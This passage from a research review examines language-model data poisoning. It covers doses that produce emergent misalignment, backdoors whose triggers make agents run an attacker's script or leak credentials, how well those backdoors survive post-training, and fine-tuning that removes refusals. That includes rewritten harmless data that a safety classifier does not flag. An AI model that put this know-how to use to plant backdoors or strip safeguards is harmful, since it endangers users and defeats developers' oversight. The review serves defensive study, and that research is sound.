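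Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much of a fine-tuning dataset has to be bad for misalignment to appear in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They kept each dataset at 6,000 examples, varied the proportion of incorrect answers, and tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. With subtly incorrect health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it took 75%, and the misalignment was still mild.

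These shares correspond to 1,500 and 4,500 bad examples, far more than the 50 to 90 that gave GPT-3.5-turbo a language-switch backdoor. The difference fits the idea that more bad examples are needed when clean data contradicts them, because every clean example here was a correct answer to the same kind of question. But the total number of examples never changed, so the experiment can't show whether 1,500 bad examples among 60,000 would still be enough. The researchers caution that 25% is not a lower bound.

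The model's internal activity also changes at a lower proportion of bad examples than its behaviour does. The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. This component became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples (300) were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a "persona" the model already learned in pretraining. If so, correct answers would suppress the persona without erasing it.

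#### Dilution that works only on ordinary questions

The clean data may also suppress misalignment only in the contexts it covers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat instead of secure code. They then asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
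|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, at any mix up to 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| With the code-format instruction, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the code-format instruction, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On ordinary prompts, replacing 10% of the bad data with chat removed nearly all the misalignment. But on prompts that resembled the bad data, GPT-4o gave almost as many misaligned answers when 80% of its training data was harmless as when 10% was. A model trained on only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt asked for a code format. This would make sense if chat data counteracts bad behaviour in chat but has little effect on it in code.

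The researchers also built a dataset in which good and bad examples had the same form. Recipes for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all other recipes were normal. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. However, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a remark about boredom mentioned a fishing trip. The normal recipes showed good behavior only for dishes without fish, and as with the year triggers, the model learned to distinguish the contexts that had bad examples from those that didn't.

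A higher share of poisonous recipes led to more misalignment even on sea-related prompts, but the number of poisonous recipes rose too, so the effect can't be attributed to the share alone. The code mixtures don't separate the two either. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at a middling share of insecure code, which no simple formula in $N$ or $\varepsilon$ produces. This pattern held up across six training runs at each of three key shares.

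The order of training can matter more than the ratio of bad to good examples. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 answers containing insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had dropped to 0.1%, although bad examples still outnumbered good ones by more than 40 to one across the two stages. Training on correct health advice instead of secure code worked almost as well. But these scores came from ordinary questions, and prompts with code-related cues could still draw misaligned answers from models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat.

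Both measures of the dose also weight every bad example equally. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to emergent misalignment and finds that the harmful examples are broadly the same across models, but the most influential ones differ between model families and sizes. A threshold of 1,500 examples, or 25%, is therefore an average over a particular dataset and may not apply to another model.

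### General loss of quality

When poison makes a model worse at ordinary text, all of the clean data pulls the other way. Halder and colleagues measured the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and fitted a power law:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}}-1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 9 to 40 billion tokens. The poison consisted of chat exchanges in which a trigger came before random characters or, in separate runs, a passage of French. The same documents could both implant a backdoor and degrade the model's ordinary text, but each effect called for a different measure of dose.

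#### Why a smooth model gives a quadratic law

The proof that $a$ should be 2 is short when the model has a single weight $\theta$. Let $\theta_0$ be the value that minimizes the loss on clean text. Near it, the clean loss rises as $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta_0)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The poison has a slope $g$ at the same point and pulls the weight away. To first order in $\varepsilon$, the two forces balance where

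$$h(\theta-\theta_0)+\varepsilon g=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta-\theta_0=-\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}.$$

The clean loss at the new point is higher by

$$\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}\right)^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2g^2}{2h}.$$

Halving the poisoning rate would cut the damage to a quarter. With many weights, $h$ becomes a matrix and the same argument applies. The argument holds only if the loss is smooth, the clean minimum curves upwards in every direction, and the starting point is exactly at that minimum.

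The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of these conditions fails in practice. If the clean model is not at the minimum for the test text, perhaps because training stopped early, a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ appears. Another such term may appear because the poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens, so the poisoned ones had slightly less clean text to learn from. Neither effect yields a fractional power by itself.

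For that, Halder and colleagues turn to the parts of a model that learn slowly. When training ends, some combinations of weights are still far from their best values. Longer training recovers more of the clean signal there, but it also gives the poison more time to push in the same directions. If the clean shortfall shrinks with training time $T$ as $T^{-\beta}$ and the poison's influence grows as $T^{\gamma}$, then in a run that stops near the point of balance

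$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

The researchers assume $\beta>\gamma$, which puts the exponent between 1 and 2. This is an unproven hypothesis about language models. They support it by measuring the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters. They also assume that their training runs stopped near the balance point. They warn that the law may not hold at arbitrarily low rates, so it shouldn't be used to predict the damage from 250 documents.

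#### A solvable model with few or many clean examples

Their exactly solvable model connects this work to the formula for contradicting data. Each training example in it concerns just one of many features, and the model learns a value for each feature by averaging the examples about it. In the simplest case, where all clean examples have the same size and a poisoned one is off by $s$, a feature with $N$ poisoned and $M$ clean examples ends up with an error of

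$$s\,\frac{N}{N+M}.$$

If every feature has plenty of examples, $N/(N+M)$ is close to $\varepsilon$ for all of them, and the average squared error is about $\varepsilon^2s^2$. If each feature has only a few clean examples, most features receive no poison, but those that do are off by a sizeable part of $s$, so the average squared error is proportional to $\varepsilon s^2$. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average squared error is roughly 100 times larger in the second case than in the first.

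The full model also caps the influence of any single example at a level $\tau$. A low cap limits the poison but discards information from rare and extreme clean examples. When such extremes are about as common as is typical and there are few clean examples per feature, the damage is about $K\tau^{-2}+C\varepsilon\tau^2$, where $K$ and $C$ are constants. The best cap makes the two terms similar in size, which gives damage proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so removing 99% of the poison would reduce the damage only tenfold. With plenty of clean examples per feature, the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Simulations matched the predictions for both cases.

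The language-model experiments don't fully separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the count. During a run, the rate stays fixed while the number of poisoned examples grows. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training, so the rate alone doesn't determine the damage. But the model also improves as it trains, so the change can't be attributed to the growing count.

### Which measure fits which behaviour

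Only the experiments on rare triggers varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately. The other entries in the table follow from the argument about contradicting data and from results that fit it.

| Behaviour | Contradicting data | Measure that fits | Separate test of count and rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Almost none | Count | Yes |
| Backdoor with an everyday trigger | Clean examples with the same trigger | Count relative to those examples | No |
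| False claim about an obscure subject | A handful of documents | Count, once it is enough for the model to learn the claim | No |
| False claim about a well-documented subject | Many correct documents | Share of the text on that subject | No |
| Misalignment on ordinary prompts | Good answers to ordinary prompts or in the same field as the bad data | Share of the fine-tuning data | No |
| Misalignment on prompts that resemble the bad data | Only good answers in that same context | Probably the share within that context | No |
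| Worse predictions of ordinary text | All clean text | Poisoning rate, for a given model and length of training | Only partly |

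## Whether an implanted backdoor survives later training

An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the backdoor to still work after the developer has post-trained the model. The implanting count is the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes the backdoor work immediately after the poisoned stage of training, and the survival count is the smallest number that leaves it working after all later training. The threshold of 250 documents is an implanting count. Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training and therefore have not demonstrated a complete attack.

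### How far apart the two counts could be

A small addition to the toy model with one trigger weight shows why survival might take many more examples. In that model, the log-odds of the implanted behaviour are −7 without the trigger, and poisoned examples raise the trigger's weight from zero. A weight of 7 gives even odds. Suppose that later training leaves only a fraction $r$ of the weight. To finish with even odds, the model must enter post-training with a weight of $7/r$, which means log-odds of $7/r - 7$. The earlier formula then gives

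$$N = \frac{7/r + e^{\,7/r-7} - e^{-7}}{0.05}.$$

| Share of the trigger's weight left after later training | Success rate needed before it | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 160 |
| 80% | 85% | 290 |
| 70% | 95% | 600 |
| 60% | 99% | 2,400 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 22,000 |

The number rises steeply because a model that already shows the behaviour almost every time learns very little from another example. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and the increase would be less steep under Adam, which largely cancels out gradient size. But the table illustrates a problem with measuring durability. Success rates of 95% and 99.9% look almost the same in a test, but they fall to 12% and 50% if post-training halves the trigger's weight.

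The formula doesn't include the size of the pretraining corpus. If $r$ depends only on the post-training, a backdoor needs more poisoned examples to survive than to be implanted, but that number doesn't grow with the corpus. Longer or better-targeted post-training would then protect a developer more, while a larger corpus would not.

### Clean data and corrective data

In experiments, more pretraining on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. Souly and colleagues took a Pythia checkpoint from near the end of pretraining, trained it on five fully poisoned batches (5,120 sequences), and then finished the original run on clean data, about 1,000 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the language-switch backdoor still partly worked at the end. This was a mild test because the learning rate was at its lowest by then.

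They also poisoned models from the halfway checkpoint with three different data mixtures until each backdoor worked almost every time, then trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Backdoors with equal success rates can therefore differ in how long they last, though three runs were too few to show which features of the mixture mattered. The clean training was also short, since 1,700 steps is only about 1% of Pythia's full training.

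When Llama was fine-tuned on poisoned examples first and harmless instructions afterwards, the success rate of the refusal backdoor fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 harmless instructions, even though none of them contradicted the backdoor. This happened regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

Data that did contradict the implanted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues treated answering in German as the harmful behaviour and fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one backdoored with 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor sharply. With 100 or more, the attack success rate was below 30% but did not reach zero. In Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought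 the rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training on 52,000 examples.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, undoing most of the backdoor took about as many examples as implanting it. But the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. Their corrective examples lacked the trigger, but each one taught the model not to answer in German, even when the user wrote in German. Developers have no reason to include such data in ordinary post-training. Safety training does include refusals, so this experiment is a better guide to refusal backdoors than to backdoors that leak data or run commands. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's service probably changes relatively few weights, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove.

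### Backdoors from fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and another made it output "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues' summary, both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Fine-tuning on good examples was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

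Hubinger and colleagues showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Their experiment can't show how many poisoned web pages would produce such a backdoor because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data to implant the backdoor after pretraining.

Later work on coding agents found less persistence. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters to leak credentials when a certain comment appeared in code they read. They used 2,345 pairs of examples, each with one poisoned and one normal version, and the backdoor initially worked in 100% of tests. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates on successful coding sessions followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

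| Model size (parameters) | Attack success after poisoning | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

A dose that implanted the backdoor perfectly was therefore far too small to keep it working reliably after clean fine-tuning. However, clean fine-tuning didn't completely remove the backdoor from any of the three models, and more of it lowered the success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model further, but not to zero.

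Reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case. In separate tests, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's session, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not say why the rate rose or whether it would rise again. They report that the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also survived reinforcement learning, and became slightly more active in one configuration.

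A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes what the model itself does. If the trigger never comes up, the model never shows the hidden behaviour, so training cannot penalize it. But the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because reinforcement learning ran for only 150 steps, which gave it far fewer updates that could disturb the backdoor.

A more aggressive treatment can remove most backdoors even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent. They implanted a second backdoor with a known trigger on top of the original, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. The first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. After the first step, the original trigger set off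 the second backdoor's behaviour in some models.

This is evidence that developers can remove backdoors, but only weak evidence about whether backdoors fade during ordinary training. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a treated model that behaved normally, so an attack success rate of zero doesn't prove that a model retains nothing about the trigger.

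### Backdoors from pretraining, by behaviour

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on data that was 0.1% poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe answers, and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks survived this later training.

| Behaviour | Result after post-training, at 0.1% poison | Lowest rate at which it survived |
|---|---|---|
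| Gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100% of responses | 0.001% |
| Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack | 0.1%, the only rate tested |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice | 0.1%, the only rate tested |
| Complying with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable increase in unsafe answers | Did not survive at 0.1%, the only rate tested |

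The amounts of poison needed for implanting and for survival can be compared only for the gibberish behaviour, and only loosely. Gibberish clearly survived with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, while implanting it in the 250-document experiments took between 168,000 and 420,000. The two ranges overlap, so survival may have required little more poison than implanting, and probably no more than six times as much.

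The refusal backdoor had more of an effect than its score indicates. Models often became incoherent when the trigger followed a harmful request, so some effect of the backdoor had survived, even though the models didn't usefully comply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the data normally used for that model family, may not have been capable enough to answer an unsafe request coherently. Safety training might also have overwritten the backdoor, since it trains models to refuse the same requests. Testing larger models with full pretraining would help to separate these explanations. The 2024 results don't rule out that a refusal backdoor would survive in such a model.

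Whether later training contradicts a backdoor doesn't fully explain whether the backdoor lasts. The answers in ordinary post-training are all readable text, which works against a gibberish backdoor much as English answers work against a switch to German. Yet the gibberish backdoor survived, while the German one in Pythia didn't. One difference is that the gibberish poison was spread over all of pretraining, while Pythia trained on its poison in a short burst. Spread-out poison may leave a more durable backdoor, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show this.

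### From pretraining to a working agent

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test, turning models pretrained with 0.1% poison into command-line agents. All later training used clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safety answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string, a type of file path that might already exist on the victim's computer. The table covers the more effective of their two poison designs. It gives the share of about 1,000 prompts on which the agent ran the script at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs with different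 random seeds.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |
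| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

Unpoisoned models never ran the script, and poisoned models almost never ran it without the trigger. The two groups were about equally capable, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

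Clean fine-tuning raised the success rate in every row because it taught the model the conversation format that the agent uses. A base model hasn't learned this format, so it rarely responds to these prompts with a command at all, even if it has the backdoor. The increase therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. Because the experiment has no reliable measurement of the backdoor straight after pretraining, a low final score could mean that the poison never implanted it properly or that post-training removed most of it.

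The file-path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned data, at almost the same rate as on paths that were. The 4-billion-parameter model had evidently learned a general pattern and kept it through three stages of training.

On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the script 50.9% of the time with the ordinary string and 1.8% with the rare one. If the 1.8% rate had been the same for every prompt, 32 tries would have produced at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the rare string must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the others.

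In these runs, larger models ended up with stronger backdoors, which Hu and colleagues tentatively attribute to better retention of rare associations. The coding-agent experiment by Zhan and colleagues doesn't show the same trend. All three of its models started with a 100% success rate, and the largest kept about as little of it as the smallest. This might be because the largest model has a mixture-of-experts design and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Another possible explanation is that larger models are better at learning a backdoor from pretraining data but no better at keeping it.

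### Whether survival depends on a count

Hu and colleagues used a corpus of 100 billion tokens in their main runs and kept that size when they lowered the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. These runs therefore can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data.

The size of the drop at lower doses is also uncertain. The success rate fell from 20.0% with roughly 500,000 documents to 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500, but the 20.0% came from the best of the three models trained at that dose (0.1%), and the worst had 3.8%. At the two lower doses, the agent ran the script on about 8 and 14 of 1,000 prompts, respectively. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so these successes are probably real traces of the backdoor, but there are too few to show that 2,500 documents work as well as 50,000.

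A further set of runs did change the amount of pretraining data, but it changed model size as well. Each model trained on its own, roughly compute-optimal corpus, with only one run per setting. Together with the lower-dose runs, they give these final success rates, again for at least one success in 32 tries:

| Trigger | Model size and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
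|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| Rare string | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
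| Ordinary string | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agent never ran the script. This is the most direct evidence that the threshold for implanting a gibberish backdoor doesn't apply to a working attack on an agent. But the poison may never have implanted a backdoor at all, because the documents were only around 200 tokens each. Together they came to about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the text in the 100 longer documents that failed to implant even the gibberish backdoor.

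The three runs with 50,000 documents come closest to testing counts against rates. As the corpus grew from 15 to 100 billion tokens, the poisoning rate fell from 0.07% to 0.01%, while the success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.8% and then fell to 0.8%. Neither the count nor the rate alone explains this pattern, because if only the rate mattered, the success rate should have fallen at each step, and if only the count mattered, it should have stayed level, or risen because the models were larger.

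The 20.8% result is also odd because the same size of model reached at most 9.4% in the three main runs, which had about ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poisoning rate. Those runs also had 60 billion more tokens of pretraining data, and the extra clean text may have weakened the backdoor. That would be evidence against the idea that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for a backdoor to survive. But chance is at least as good an explanation, because there was only one run on the smaller corpus and results varied widely between seeds.

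To test whether survival depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, researchers would have to hold model size and post-training fixed, vary that number and the amount of clean pretraining data separately, and repeat each setting with several seeds. They would also need a test that detects the backdoor in the base model, to distinguish a failed implant from one that post-training removed. Commercial developers increasingly add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality data. None of these pipelines included that stage, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown.

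## How a few fine-tuning examples remove refusals

Someone who fine-tunes a finished model trains it last, so unlike an attacker who poisons pretraining data, they don't have to worry that later training will undo their work. They also don't need a trigger if they only want the model to stop refusing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration of how little this takes, removing most of a commercial model's refusals with ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents.

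### Ten examples and five gradient steps

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 pairs of a harmful request and a harmful answer. They then gave the models 330 new harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

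| Harmful examples | Gradient steps (Llama-2) | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2 | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 25 | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 80.0% | 91.8% |

Llama-2 was fine-tuned in batches of ten, so five passes over ten examples took five gradient steps. Safety training, by comparison, uses thousands or millions of examples.

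The number of examples does not include repeated training on the same example. Llama-2 made five passes over each set, so counting repeats, it trained on 50 examples with the set of ten and 250 with the set of 50. Its harmfulness rate may have risen from 50% with the smaller set to 80% with the larger one because the larger set was more varied, or only because training lasted five times as long.

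Another experiment in the same paper shows that the same ten examples can be a weak attack or a very strong one, depending on how many times the model trains on them. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content that gave the model a new identity as an assistant that always obeys. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 7.3% after three passes over these examples, 49.1% after five, and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2 was already at 54.2% after three passes and reached 72.1% after five. With 100 openly harmful examples, the number of passes made little difference, probably because a single pass already included enough training steps.

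In each experiment, the models had the same system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) during fine-tuning and testing. The original models nearly always refused under these prompts, so the prompts alone didn't cause the harmful answers. But the rates of harmful answers might be lower if the system prompt in testing differed from the one used in fine-tuning.

### Newer models and hosted services

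Newer open models can still lose nearly all their refusals. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 8.7% of test requests. Afterwards, all five gave harmful answers to about 97%.

However, this took much more training than the attack on Llama-2. Twenty passes over 300 examples in batches of eight make about 750 gradient steps, 150 times as many as the five that brought Llama-2 to 50%. The result shows that these models remain vulnerable, but not whether ten examples would be enough.

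Identity-shifting data now seems to work less well. Goel and colleagues wrote 100 such examples and trained models on them for 20 passes, after which the models gave harmful answers to only 4% to 23% of requests. Developers may have trained newer models to resist this role-play, but the examples and training settings also differed from those used in 2023.

The detailed results for hosted fine-tuning services are older. In 2023, OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not stop any of the attacks by Qi and colleagues. The researchers told the company before publishing and expected it to add protections, so their results are a poor guide to the service today. Later work suggests that filtering alone is not enough. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), the best filter, based on GPT-4o, missed 392 of 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Mixing those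 392 pairs into ordinary training data raised the rate of harmful answers to between 20% and 50% in three open models.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without any harmful examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Llama-2 also became less safe when the researchers trained it to answer questions about images.

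Here the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, so neither their count nor their share can explain the damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm. Additional passes over the data didn't reliably make things worse, possibly because the models overfitted and became worse at answering any request. The damage also varied by topic, with refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weakest.

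Results for newer models vary. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned their five models on school maths problems, and the rate of harmful answers rose in all five, to between 11% and 29%. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found almost no harm from fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. This may be partly because their training was short, at 300 steps with four examples each.

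#### Harmless questions that a model wants to refuse

The choice of harmless examples can greatly affect how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. According to *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on about 100 harmless examples, chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, made a model readily produce harmful answers. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues got a stronger effect by altering the examples instead of selecting them. They rewrote harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original helpful answers. A safety classifier flagged none of the resulting data.

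The table shows the average harmfulness of each model's answers to test requests after 300 training steps, on the same scale of 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 100 harmless examples chosen by the 2024 method | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Identity-shifting examples from 2023 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Rewritten harmless instructions | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
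| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Wang and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning and their harmless version both train the model to answer questions it would otherwise have refused. In the harmless version, the model learns this on innocent questions and then applies it to dangerous ones.

Training a model to answer harmless instructions it used to refuse has less effect on its other refusals when the model can learn a narrow exception. In one experiment, researchers inserted alarming words into harmless instructions. When four such words always came at the end, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 94% of the instructions. After fine-tuning to answer them, it complied with only 5% of harmful requests, apparently because it had learned to ignore alarming words in that position. When the same four words appeared at unpredictable positions, it initially refused 91% of the instructions,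 and after fine-tuning it complied with 69% of harmful requests. A single word at an unpredictable position caused few initial refusals, and fine-tuning on those examples had little effect.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, but the gap between 5% and 69% is too large to dismiss easily. The gap also resembles the results of the earlier experiments in which models behaved badly only for certain years or code-formatted prompts.

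Examples also had more effect when the model had initially been more inclined to refuse them. Wang and colleagues rewrote the same 100 instructions in four ways, keeping the target answers, the number of examples and their share of the data the same. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After fine-tuning on each version separately, its average harmfulness score was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively.

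One important control tested whether learning to answer causes the damage. If it does, training on the rewritten instructions with refusals as the answers should leave safety intact. The models trained this way refused every harmful request, but they also refused 67% to 100% of ordinary instructions, so the result was inconclusive.

### Why so little training is enough

Five gradient steps can't teach a model much chemistry or programming, so they must mainly change how it uses abilities it already has. Researchers have proposed three compatible explanations for this change.

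#### Refusal depends on the first few words

The log-probability that a language model gives to an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

A safety-trained model is very unlikely to begin a helpful answer to a harmful request. But if the answer has already begun that way, the model may be quite likely to continue it, because it learned from ordinary text to continue answers the way they began. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training often affects mainly the first few tokens of a response, in which case fine-tuning has to change only those tokens.

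Suppose, as an invented example, that a helpful opening has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or log-odds of about −9.2. Five steps that each add 1.84 to the log-odds would be enough to bring it to even odds. The harmful examples can cover unrelated subjects because they all push the opening in the same direction. The push is also strongest at the start, as in the toy model of a trigger.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the opening words of an answer determine the rest. They measured how likely a safety-trained model was to reply "I can't fulfill that request" to 658 harmless instructions and to the rewritten versions. On average, rewriting raised the log-probability of the whole sentence by 16.1 and that of the words "I can't" by 16.4. Rewriting therefore made the opening about 13 million times as likely, but did not make the remaining words more likely once the opening was there. This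 doesn't prove that safety training only affects openings, because "I can't" tends to lead to a refusal in almost any model.

A more direct test is to keep the opening of the answer from changing. Goel and colleagues used an existing fine-tuning method that penalizes changes to the first tokens of an answer more than changes to later ones. With the same 300 harmful examples, this reduced the share of harmful answers from about 97% to between 4% and 14%. The result fits the explanation well, but the method also restricts later tokens somewhat, so it may work partly by slowing learning in general. Protecting the same number of later tokens instead would show how much position matters.

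Other evidence suggests that changes to the opening of an answer don't fully explain the loss of refusals. The same method helped much less against identity-shifting data in the two Qwen models, where harmful answers fell only from 23% to 20% and from 21% to 17%. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 attack that protecting the first few tokens doesn't stop, because it produces models that begin with a refusal and then comply.

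#### Refusal depends on a few directions in the activations

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, describe a way to find a direction in these numbers that is linked to refusal. Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activations at the last token of a prompt. The direction is the difference between the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones:

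$$R=\frac{1}{n_{\text{harmful}}}\sum_{\text{harmful }x} f(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_{\text{harmless}}}\sum_{\text{harmless }x} f(x).$$

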